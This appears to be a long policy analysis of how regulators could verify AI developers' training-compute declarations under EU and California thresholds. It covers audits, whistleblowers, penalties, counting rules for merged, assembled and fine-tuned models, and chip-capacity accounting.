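Erben and colleagues say that direct verification would require giving the authority, or a third party it trusts, access to the hardware. An auditor inside the company could read the original training logs instead of extracts. The auditor could also count the parameters in the model file and run a short stretch of training with a profiler, a program that measures how many operations a model performs.

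For the model in the table, this would quickly confirm the 300 billion parameters and the operations per token. Confirming the 10 trillion tokens would be harder, because a finished model does not contain a count of the data used to train it. The auditor would have to compare the training logs with saved copies of the model, job schedules and bills. To hide half the run, the company would have to alter all of these consistently, including records that its engineers use every day, which is possible but much harder than putting two false numbers on a form.

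An audit also needs to cover the compute calculation itself. The annual audits due in Illinois from 2028 are compliance audits, as Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Checking whether a company follows its safety framework is different from recalculating each model's compute. Recalculation matters even at companies that the Illinois law clearly covers, because a developer with one model above 10^26 operations may have placed another just below that threshold.

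California considered a similar requirement in an early version of SB 53, which would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. At the federal level, the accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 calls for external auditors to assess safety controls. The accord is voluntary and, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, sets no detailed standards for what the auditors must test.

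Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recently signed California laws. One creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. On 18 November, Governor Newsom also released recommendations that would require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. The recommendations need new legislation to take effect.

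According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the expert group also wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous, of the evaluation organisation METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. That pressure could easily affect a compute audit, because the definitions leave much to judgement. For example, an auditor who wanted to be hired again might readily accept that only the best of five reinforcement learning runs counts towards the declared figure.

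In a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" so that government can verify companies' claims. For compute, this would mean having enough people who can read training logs and do not depend on the developer for future contracts.

Another of the governor's recommendations would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This differs from a model's training compute, but the state would at least begin to receive compute figures and would need staff who could question them.

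### Reports from employees

An employee who worked on the run in the table might know that it used 10 trillion tokens. That person could expose false inputs that are consistent with each other, and could tell the regulator which logs to request. They might also reveal whether the company made a mistake or knew the figure was wrong, which is hard to establish from the numbers alone.

In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the existing whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. Erben and colleagues want protection to cover employees of both cloud companies and AI developers, and they want secure channels for anonymous reports. They leave open whether the directive is already sufficient.

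SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the act. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that companies must provide an anonymous reporting process. If an employee shows that a violation probably occurred, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct.

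National Law Review describes covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who schedule training jobs and the accountants who pay for them are the most likely to know the true number of chip-hours, but neither group clearly fits that description. The governor's expert group recommends extending protection to contractors and former employees, which would help some of these people but would not by itself remove the restriction to safety work.

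The protection applies to employees of frontier developers. A company that declares 9.5 × 10^25 operations is claiming to be below the 10^26 threshold, and therefore not a frontier developer unless another of its models exceeds it. An employee who says the figure is false may have to prove that the true total exceeded 10^26 before the act protects them. Other California laws may still apply, but someone deciding whether to risk their job would want more certainty.

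A regulator also has to check what an employee reports. Large training runs involve many teams, so an employee who saw 12 million chip-hours on a dashboard may not know that a third of them were used for another model.

### Penalties and the burden of proof

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models by requesting information, evaluating models, and fining providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

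Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that makes materially false statements about its compliance, or fails to publish required documents, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of a year's sales. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. Because the act doesn't require developers to declare a compute figure, there may be no false figure to penalise. The state could instead argue that the company failed to publish its documents, but it would first have to prove that the company had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

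*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. For compute, those suspicions would probably begin with outside estimates, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also used to describe which models had passed the threshold. Such estimates can justify questioning a company, but with errors of a factor of three or more, they would rarely prove a violation.

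Showing that a provider's model is above the threshold is not enough to prove that the provider broke the EU rules. For a declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the 30% margin extends to 1.17 × 10^25. If the true total is 1.1 × 10^25, the Commission would have trouble faulting the estimate unless the provider already knew the higher total. An auditor whose measurement could be 10% too high would need a result above 1.3 × 10^25 to show that the estimate was outside the margin. The company in the table, with a true total of 1.8 × 10^25, is far enough above the margin for a competent audit to establish that its figure was wrong.

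## Compute divided among several models

An auditor who confirms every operation a company performed still has to decide which model each operation belongs to. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. It then makes three copies and trains each further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, one on computer code, one on mathematics and one on medicine. The company has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but each version took only 8 × 10^24, which is below it. Whether the threshold applies depends on whether the three versions are one model or several, and on how the company combines them.

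### When two versions are one model

Two versions of a model can have the same structure and almost the same parameters when one has had only a little more training than the other. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that such versions often, but not always, behave alike, and that it may be impractical to impose the same duties on each. They leave the problem to policymakers, who could regulate developers or families of models instead.

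The European Commission's guidelines interpret "model" broadly because techniques such as merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. They treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model, even when others do the work on the provider's behalf. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, such later work is "never a new model". A provider therefore can't restart the compute count by renaming an updated model.

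This works well when versions follow one another. If the provider in the example had trained a single copy on code, then mathematics, then medicine, the final model's total would clearly be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines are less clear about versions that branch off from the same base. A literal reading treats all three versions as one model with a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the company never combines them. But the guidelines also call for counting the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the training on medicine did not contribute to those of the version that writes code. On that reading, each version has a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

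The second reading, which counts each version separately, fits the purpose of the threshold better. Under the first, a provider that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model and 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP to make each of 20 customised versions would reach 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, although no version had taken more than 6.25 × 10^24. The same question arises at the higher threshold in California's SB 53, which does not define when two versions are the same model.

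### Separate models that answer together

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models that a developer uses together. All the models may answer a request, with software choosing the best answer, or a router may send each request to the model best suited to it. Users may see a single product, but each model has its own parameters. By contrast, a developer usually trains the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model together, so the model has one training-compute figure.

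In their study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues would not add up the training compute of an ensemble's members, because using models together does not change their parameters. Under this approach, the provider in the example would have three models at 8 × 10^24 FLOP each, all below the threshold. They argue that an ensemble usually makes better use of its members' existing abilities without creating new ones, so it is unlikely to have high-impact capabilities if none of its members has them.

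Language models tend to answer better when they can also see another model's answer, even one from a weaker model. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes an experiment in which researchers used this effect to combine six openly available models. The combination outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test and cost less to run. Training each of the six models took fewer than 10^26 operations, and Harned considers it unclear how compute thresholds would apply to the combination.

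AlpacaEval estimates which answers people would prefer, so a high score is weak evidence of dangerous abilities. The experiment also doesn't show that a group of small models can match one that the American laws cover, because GPT-4o was probably below 10^26. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model exceeded that figure at the end of 2024, when GPT-4o was already in use.

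Adding up the models' compute would also be hard in practice. A customer can combine models from several providers without telling any of them, and it is not obvious whose compute figure should then rise.

The Commission treats high-risk AI systems, such as products used in employment and border control, differently. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines treat several systems with a combined purpose as one, so that providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. A similar rule for general-purpose models would be based on the product instead of the parameters. But the draft covers a system's purpose and does not change how a provider counts training compute.

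### Merged models

Merging combines several sets of parameters into one. The simplest method is to average them, so a parameter that is 0.2 in one version and 0.4 in another becomes 0.3 in the merged model.

Erben and colleagues discuss two uses of merging. A developer may average copies saved at different points in one training run, which can help the model handle unfamiliar data. Copies saved after 4, 5 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP share most of their training, so the merged model's total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount the run took. A developer may also merge versions trained on different data to combine their skills. Erben and colleagues would then count the shared base once and add the compute that went into each version separately. If the base took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and each of three versions took another 2 × 10^24, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25. Adding the full totals of the three versions would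 count the base three times and give 2.4 × 10^25, twice what the developer used.

The European Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to train the parameters that go into a merged model. Under either standard, merging would therefore take the provider over the threshold, even though it requires almost no computation. Averaging three 400-billion-parameter versions takes about 1.2 × 10^12 operations, fewer than a model of that size needs to generate two tokens. The chip records would show nothing unusual, so an auditor would have to know where the parameters came from. The provider could cross the threshold months after its last training run ended, and would then have two weeks to notify the Commission.

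Erben and colleagues also worry that counting rules could discourage merging, which they consider a useful technique. Some developers already merge parallel training branches as standard practice, and they cite Meta's work on Llama 3 as an example. The benefits of merging diminish as more training goes into the separate versions, so a merged model with a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP will probably be less capable than one trained with the same amount in a single run. The study's rule for merged models still somewhat overstates their likely ability, but it avoids counting the same work twice.

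### Models assembled from existing ones

A developer can also combine existing models into a larger one. For example, it can use several trained models as the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model and add a part that chooses between them. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the component that took the most compute. They compare such a model to an ensemble because it relies on abilities its components already have.

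| How the provider uses the three versions | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble or router | 8 × 10^24 FLOP for each model | No specific rule |
| Merged into one set of parameters | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Assembled into a larger model | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

It is hard to see why an assembled model should have a lower compute figure than a merged one. Both result from the same 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training. An assembled model can keep all three sets of parameters, while merging blends them and may lose some of what each version learned. According to the study itself, assembled models meet its general test for counting compute, so its rule for them is an exception.

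The study also gives a larger example, in which a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP. Adding them up gives 10^26, while the largest-component rule gives 10^25. Erben and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit their rule, "hiding" FLOP by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They say there is no evidence that this would become a common way around thresholds, or that it makes more efficient use of compute. They therefore prefer the largest-component rule for practical reasons, but accept that regulators may have to add up the compute of all the components if developers begin to exploit it.

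The lack of evidence that developers divide training among several models is only mildly reassuring, because the leading developers publish so little about how they build their models that outsiders might not notice. It is more reassuring that the method may not save compute. If it doesn't, a company that uses it spends compute on every component and may get a weaker model than a single run would have produced.

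Providers in the EU can't safely rely on the largest-component rule. The European Commission drew on advice from the JRC's pool of experts, but its guidelines count the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a provider builds into a new model, not just those from the largest component.

For models that handle several kinds of data, Erben and colleagues recommend adding the compute used to train each component. If a developer joined a text model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP to an image model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the reported total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If both components were language models, the largest-component rule would give 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues justify the addition on the grounds that both kinds of training changed parameters in the final model, but that is equally true of two language models.

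### Expanding an existing model

A developer can also enlarge one model instead of combining several. In this method, called model expansion, the developer keeps the trained parameters, adds new ones and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one that starts from scratch because some of its parameters are already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos put the reduction in training compute at 20% to 76%. A model that would take 10^25 FLOP from scratch could therefore take between 2.4 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

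The range comes from experiments with different methods and models. One method, which started from models half the final size, saved 22.5% for GPT2-Medium and 44.7% for BERT-Base, both language models. A second method saved 39.2% for BERT-Base, 59.9% for GPT-Base (the highest for a language model) and 76.4% for the image model DeiT-B. BERT-Base has about 110 million parameters, less than a three-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, so it is uncertain whether similar savings are possible near the legal thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that researchers did not design the experiments behind such estimates to measure compute savings.

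Expanding a trained model raises the legal question of whether the compute used to train the original counts toward the total. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 5 × 10^24 FLOP to expand it. Each amount is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above it. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the AI Act would probably cover this model because the act refers to cumulative compute. The Commission's guidelines support this conclusion, since the expanded model includes the original parameters.

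When a company expands an existing model, the original training and the expansion may total only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, yet the model may be as capable as one that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch. Better accounting can't solve this problem, because the company can report its compute accurately and remain below the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the thresholds for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States, assuming that expansion saves half the compute. The thresholds could be as low as 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 to allow for a saving of 76%.

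A lower threshold for expanded models would treat some of them unfairly. If expansion saved only 20% for a model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, training it from scratch would have taken 3.75 × 10^24. That is well below the ordinary EU threshold, but the model would exceed the stricter of the two proposed limits. Regulators would also have to decide how much a model must grow before the lower threshold applies. Better data and training methods can save just as much compute without making a model subject to the lower threshold, so a special rule for expansion would give developers a reason to describe their work as something else. The savings are a better argument for reviewing the general threshold than for adding a separate one.

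### Successive fine-tuning

A company could also keep a model below a threshold, then continue its general training and call it fine-tuning. When Pistillo and Villalobos examined this possibility, President Biden's executive order was still in force and did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have counted fine-tuning only if the original model already exceeded 10^26 operations. SB 53 now counts the developer's later fine-tuning however much compute the original model used, so this gap no longer exists in California.

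Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when all rounds together exceed 15% of the original training compute, to avoid counting every small adjustment. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and at the end of 2024 Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

They derived the 15% from *Chinchilla*, a paper on how a language model's prediction error falls as training increases. The error in that paper's data varies by about 1% by chance, so they looked for a 2% improvement to be reasonably sure it was real. In their version of the scaling law, error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so reducing it by 2% takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute. They rounded the 14.4% increase up to 15%. If training a model at the American threshold costs about $100 million, as they estimate, a company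 would need to spend another $15 million to reach this limit.

Adopting the proposal now would narrow the American laws. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 1.2 × 10^25. SB 53 applies because the total is 1.02 × 10^26, but under the 15% rule the fine-tuning would not count and the law would not apply. The rule could also miss important changes. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks using only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

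### When another company modifies the model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third test is only an indication of such a change.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that fine-tuned it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would not become a provider under this test, although that is half the amount that triggers the presumption of systemic risk for a whole model. The Commission chose a relative limit because a larger model takes more compute to train on the same additional data. It expects a modification of this size to make a significant difference, but gives no calculation to support the one-third figure. According to the scaling law that Pistillo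 and Villalobos use, a third more compute would reduce prediction error by about 4% if the new data were similar to the old.

If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the fallback limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for an original that carries systemic risk. For any other original, the fallback is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, which can be much stricter than the normal limit. If such an original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the normal limit would be 3 × 10^24, 90 times the fallback. A company therefore has good reason to ask the original provider for the figure or estimate it. The fallback is more lenient only in unusual cases, such as when the Commission has designated a model that took less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk.

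A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its modification. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

The one-third test leaves a gap for models just below the threshold. Suppose one company publishes a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and an unrelated company trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. If the first company had done all the training, the total of 1.05 × 10^25 would require it to notify the Commission. But the modification took only 31% of the original compute, so the second company does not meet the one-third test, and the first company is not responsible for the second company's training.

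Under the one-third test, a modified model's total training compute can exceed 10^25 FLOP without either company having to report the total, but only if the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The second company could still become a provider if the model had clearly changed, and the Commission could designate the model on other grounds.

The guidelines also do not specify whether several smaller modifications by the same company should be added together. Pistillo and Villalobos avoid this problem by applying their 15% limit to all rounds of fine-tuning combined. The Commission thinks that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute and says its test is mainly meant for the future.

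### Development shared between companies

It can be unclear which company has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through the provider's online service without receiving the parameters. The European Commission would assess such cases individually, and control over the parameters may be an important factor. If a company pays a contractor to develop a model and then puts it on the market under its own name, the company is the provider. The model's compute is therefore still counted as one total when several contractors share the work. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself.

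California's law is less specific. Its revenue test includes affiliated companies, but its compute definition refers to modifications by "the developer". If one subsidiary trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another added 3 × 10^25, the companies might argue that neither had trained a model with more than 10^26. A court might well reject that argument, but a clearer definition would prevent it.

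Casper and colleagues would count legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. Under this definition, companies with a contract to work together could not stay below a compute threshold by passing a partly trained model between them. Informal cooperation would be harder to cover, and they leave crowdsourced projects and other collaborative development to more detailed standards.

Casper and colleagues also propose that a developer should not have to count the compute used to develop open models released by others, because the necessary records are often missing and anyone can already use those models. But the developer might have to count the compute for its own recent open releases, such as those from the six months before work on the new model began. Otherwise, a company could publish a partly trained model, build on it, and leave the earlier compute out of its count.

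Suppose a company in March releases a base model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and in June begins developing it further with another 4 × 10^24. Under the proposal, the total is 1.2 × 10^25. If the further development began in December instead, the company would count only 4 × 10^24, although the earlier training would have contributed just as much to the finished model. The Commission's rule has no such time limit, since it treats a provider's later work as part of the same model no matter when the provider released that model.

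### Engineering reasons and avoidance

Developers have good reasons unrelated to regulation for using all these techniques. A router can send easy questions to a cheaper model, and fine-tuning can adapt a model to a customer's needs. Researchers described averaging saved copies of a model in 2018, years before the first compute threshold. Expansion can also save money. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP on H100 chips costs about $14 million, so an expansion that halved the compute would save about $7 million.

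A regulator can't infer that a company is trying to avoid a threshold just because it divides compute among several models. Stronger evidence would be a decision that made the model worse or more expensive and had no other explanation. For example, a company might plan a single run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, then divide it into separate models on legal advice, even though its engineers expected a poorer result. Planning documents and internal messages could reveal this, but the compute records would show only several ordinary training runs.

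The company's motive often doesn't affect whether a model is covered. A merged model with a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the EU threshold whether or not the company merged it for technical reasons. Motive matters more when a regulator is considering a penalty and the company has relied on a defensible reading of the rules. A provider that reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the assembled model in the example could cite Erben and colleagues' study, which the Commission's own research service published. The Commission could reject the figure under its guidelines but would have difficulty showing that the provider had acted in bad faith.

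## Idle capacity, other workloads and unreported training runs

To rule out an undeclared training run, a regulator has to account for everything a company's chips did over a given period.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of an H100. In 90 days they could perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed, or 3.1 × 10^26 at 40% utilisation. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold for systemic risk, would use about 3% of that 40%-utilisation total, or all the chips for three days. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, would use about a third, or all the chips for 29 days.

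### The capacity account

Each hour of chip time goes to one of five uses:

available chip time = declared training + experiments + serving users + other work + idle time

The table shows an invented account for the 90 days, with a different utilisation for each kind of work.

| Use | Share of chip time | Chip-hours (millions) | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 30% | 64.8 | 40% | 9.3 × 10^25 |
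| Experiments | 25% | 54.0 | 30% | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| Serving users | 30% | 64.8 | 20% | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| Other work | 5% | 10.8 | 30% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Idle time | 10% | 21.6 | None | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 216.0 | | 2.1 × 10^26 |

A regulator that knows only the total of 216 million chip-hours can check that the entries add up to it, but many other sets of entries would give the same total. If serving users took 26% of the chip time instead of 30%, the other 4% would be enough for a second run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP would be much harder to overlook, because it would need 32% of the chip time, nearly as much as the experiments and idle time combined.

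The company's account adds up in chip-hours but not in operations. If the regulator assumed 40% utilisation throughout, it would expect 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP but find only 2.1 × 10^26 in the account. The missing 10^26 FLOP is as large as a training run at the American threshold. Every entry is true, and the gap arises because the chips were idle for a tenth of the time and ran less efficiently when they were not training. Changing the assumed utilisation from 20% to 60% raises the expected total from 1.6 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, an increase of about 31 times the EU threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, gives an even wider range of utilisation for individual workloads, from below 1% to around 90%.

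Researchers call this kind of check compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use it to prove a negative, for example that it trained no model above a compute threshold. The developer would verify all its workloads, showing that none was part of training such a model and that together they used the full capacity of its data centres.

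An honest declaration may still differ from a count taken from the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they recomputed intermediate results to save memory. A regulator comparing the two figures would find 5 × 10^24 operations unexplained. For the declared run in the table, recomputing the whole forward pass would add about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold. The company and the regulator therefore have to agree beforehand whether to count repeated operations.

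The unexplained remainder also has to be smaller than the run the regulator is looking for, which is harder to achieve as companies grow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the computing capacity of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s could perform 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A run at the EU threshold would use 0.2% of that total, and a run at the American threshold would use 1.8%. Epoch's 90% range is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100s, and the difference between those two figures is enough capacity for about 290 runs at the EU threshold over the same 90 days.

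### How developers divide their compute

The invented account probably gives declared training too large a share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final runs that produced their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. At two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they accounted for 12.3% and 22.6% over periods ending in 2025. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

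The spending totals for the Chinese companies are fairly reliable because they come from stock-market filings, but the cost of the final runs is less certain. Denain and Wu mostly took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI's database and converted them into dollars, using assumed ranges for utilisation and the price of a chip-hour. Excluding MiniMax's Hailuo video models considerably lowers the company's share, to 12.2%, with a range from 6.4% to 23.5%.

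These figures are also shares of spending. Research jobs tend to use chips less fully because of failed runs, debugging and waiting, so final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. If research ran at half the utilisation of final training, OpenAI's final runs, at 9.6% of spending, would account for about 17.5% of the FLOP.

The OpenAI figures come from documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. They include projections for the end of that year. Epoch AI reports $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and an estimated $2 billion for research. The final training runs of released models cost about $500 million, so most of the spending that OpenAI called training must have gone to something other than those runs. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research.

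A regulator can't assume that a company's internal categories match legal ones. An entry for "experiments" may contain only small tests, or it may include a large model that the company finished and decided not to release. California's law could still cover that model.

Total spending is also a poor guide to the size of any one training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for 2025. Yet the final training run for its flagship model was probably smaller for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

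Even knowing the number of chips in a particular run leaves its training compute very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch separately estimates the model's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about half as much. The two estimates are compatible if utilisation was 21% or lower, or if the chips spent part of the time on other work.

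### Claims of idleness

Idle capacity is chip time that a company had available but says it did not use. The table lists 21.6 million idle chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, they could have supplied 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for three training runs at the EU threshold. If the regulator calculates idle time by subtracting the other entries from the total, an undeclared run would be counted as idle time.

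A chip can have low utilisation without being idle. If it trains a model at 40% of its peak speed, the other 60% is not available for a second model. If a company reports that it used 40% of its theoretical capacity, the regulator needs to know whether all the chips were working at that rate or some were switched off.

Chips can be idle for ordinary reasons. Some are waiting for repair or for the next job, and a company that serves users needs spare capacity for busy hours. But at $2 per chip-hour, the idle time in the example would cost $43 million, so a company should be able to explain it.

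The timing of the idle hours matters as much as the total. A total of 21.6 million idle chip-hours could mean that 10,000 chips were idle for the full 90 days, that all 100,000 were idle for nine days, or that every chip was idle for 2.4 hours a day. In the first two cases, a large block of chips was free long enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Short gaps scattered across many chips would be much less useful for training. A regulator should therefore ask which chips were idle and when.

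A regulator cannot tell from invoices whether chips were used or idle, because a customer that reserves chips for a month may pay for them either way. Job schedules and power readings for individual machines are better evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that a machine draws considerably more power when working than when idle, although power does not rise in direct proportion to the number of operations. Many chips also count the instructions they execute. If only the company collects these records, the regulator still has to trust the company.

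### Telling training from other work

To check the other entries, a regulator has to know what the busy chips were doing. Heim and colleagues call this task workload classification. Large training runs use many connected chips at a steady rate for weeks, and the chips exchange data in characteristic patterns. Serving users produces a different pattern. Cloud companies already collect much of this information to keep their systems running, according to the researchers' interviews with six of them.

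In one set of tests, software that classified AI workloads by their technical traces was right 95% of the time. The underlying dataset covered more than 3,000 workloads and ten types of model. But Heim and colleagues warn that researchers mostly ran the workloads in such studies themselves, on a small range of hardware, so workloads in real data centres may be harder to classify.

Software that classifies workloads with 95% accuracy could still produce mostly false alarms, because few workloads are large training runs. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 large workloads, of which ten are reportable, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 of the others, so roughly five out of six alerts would be wrong. This would be tolerable if an alert led only to a question to the customer. Heim and colleagues suggest combining automatic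 checks with customers' declarations and follow-up enquiries.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that nobody has systematically tested classifiers that identify training runs against customers who deliberately disguise their work, and that these classifiers become less accurate when a run is spread over several cloud companies. Power consumption alone is weaker evidence of training, since climate simulations and financial modelling can also keep many chips busy for long periods.

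Even a perfect classifier would not settle which experiments and other work legally count towards a model's compute total. Chip activity can help a regulator find a run that deserves an explanation, but the regulator also needs the company's development records to decide how the law treats that run.

### Registers of large clusters

A regulator could estimate a company's total computing capacity from a register of large clusters, which would list the location, size and owner of each large group of connected chips. Erben and colleagues suggest mapping these clusters from public announcements, owners' reports and chip makers' sales records, with satellite images as a further check. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s.

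President Biden's executive order, no longer in force, included such a rule, requiring companies to report the existence and location of clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s and fast internal connections. The 100,000 chips in the example have exactly that peak speed, so the company would not have had to report them. At 40% utilisation, a cluster a tenth of the size could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. A register meant to support the EU threshold would therefore need a much lower limit.

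The EU already has a partial register of data centres. Heim and colleagues note that its energy rules require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use. That is enough power for a few hundred H100s. The reports could help the Commission find sites within the EU, but they would not identify who trained a model there.

A register of AI computing sites would have to cover more than the well-known developers, because Epoch AI tentatively estimates that most AI computing capacity lies outside the five frontier developers with the most resources. It would also have to name both the owners and the users of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and SpaceXAI's parent company rents out some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. The register would need frequent updates as leases changed.

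### Identity checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies could identify the customers behind large rentals, much as banks check who is opening an account. Erben and colleagues suggest that the check could cover a customer's ownership, corporate structure and purpose. The executive order required US cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained very large models, but it did not require them to report American customers.

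These checks are practical because few customers can rent enough chips for a reportable run, but the cut-off for deciding which customers to check has to be right. Heim and colleagues say a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. By the standard formula, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26. A cloud company that set its cut-off at 60,000 chips would miss some customers capable of a reportable run.

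An identity check shows who had the means to train a large model. This adds little for a company such as OpenAI, which is already known to rent a great deal of compute. It is more useful for finding developers unknown to regulators.

### What cloud companies can report

Cloud companies also know how much computing their customers use. Some of the main kinds of information that Heim and colleagues describe relate more closely than others to the work on the chips.

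| Information | Do cloud companies already collect it? | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours of access | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used |
| Power use and data traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | The likely type and size of a workload |
| Activity of individual chips | Some do | A closer estimate of the operations performed |
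| The customer's code and data | No | Which model the work belonged to |

Billing records are hard for a customer to falsify, because the cloud company creates them and wants to be paid. They are the best check on a developer that has supplied false but consistent inputs. If a developer declares 6.3 million chip-hours for a model and its cloud company billed it for 7 million in total, there is little room for a second large run. If the bill was for 70 million, it sets only a loose upper limit on the model's chip-hours, and the developer has to explain the other 63.7 million.

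Cloud records are less useful when the same company develops the model and owns the chips. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use chips that belong to their parent companies, so no outside supplier bills them for that use. Heim and colleagues warn that two closely linked firms could also have an incentive to agree on false reports. They suggest additional outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and, where necessary, direct inspections.

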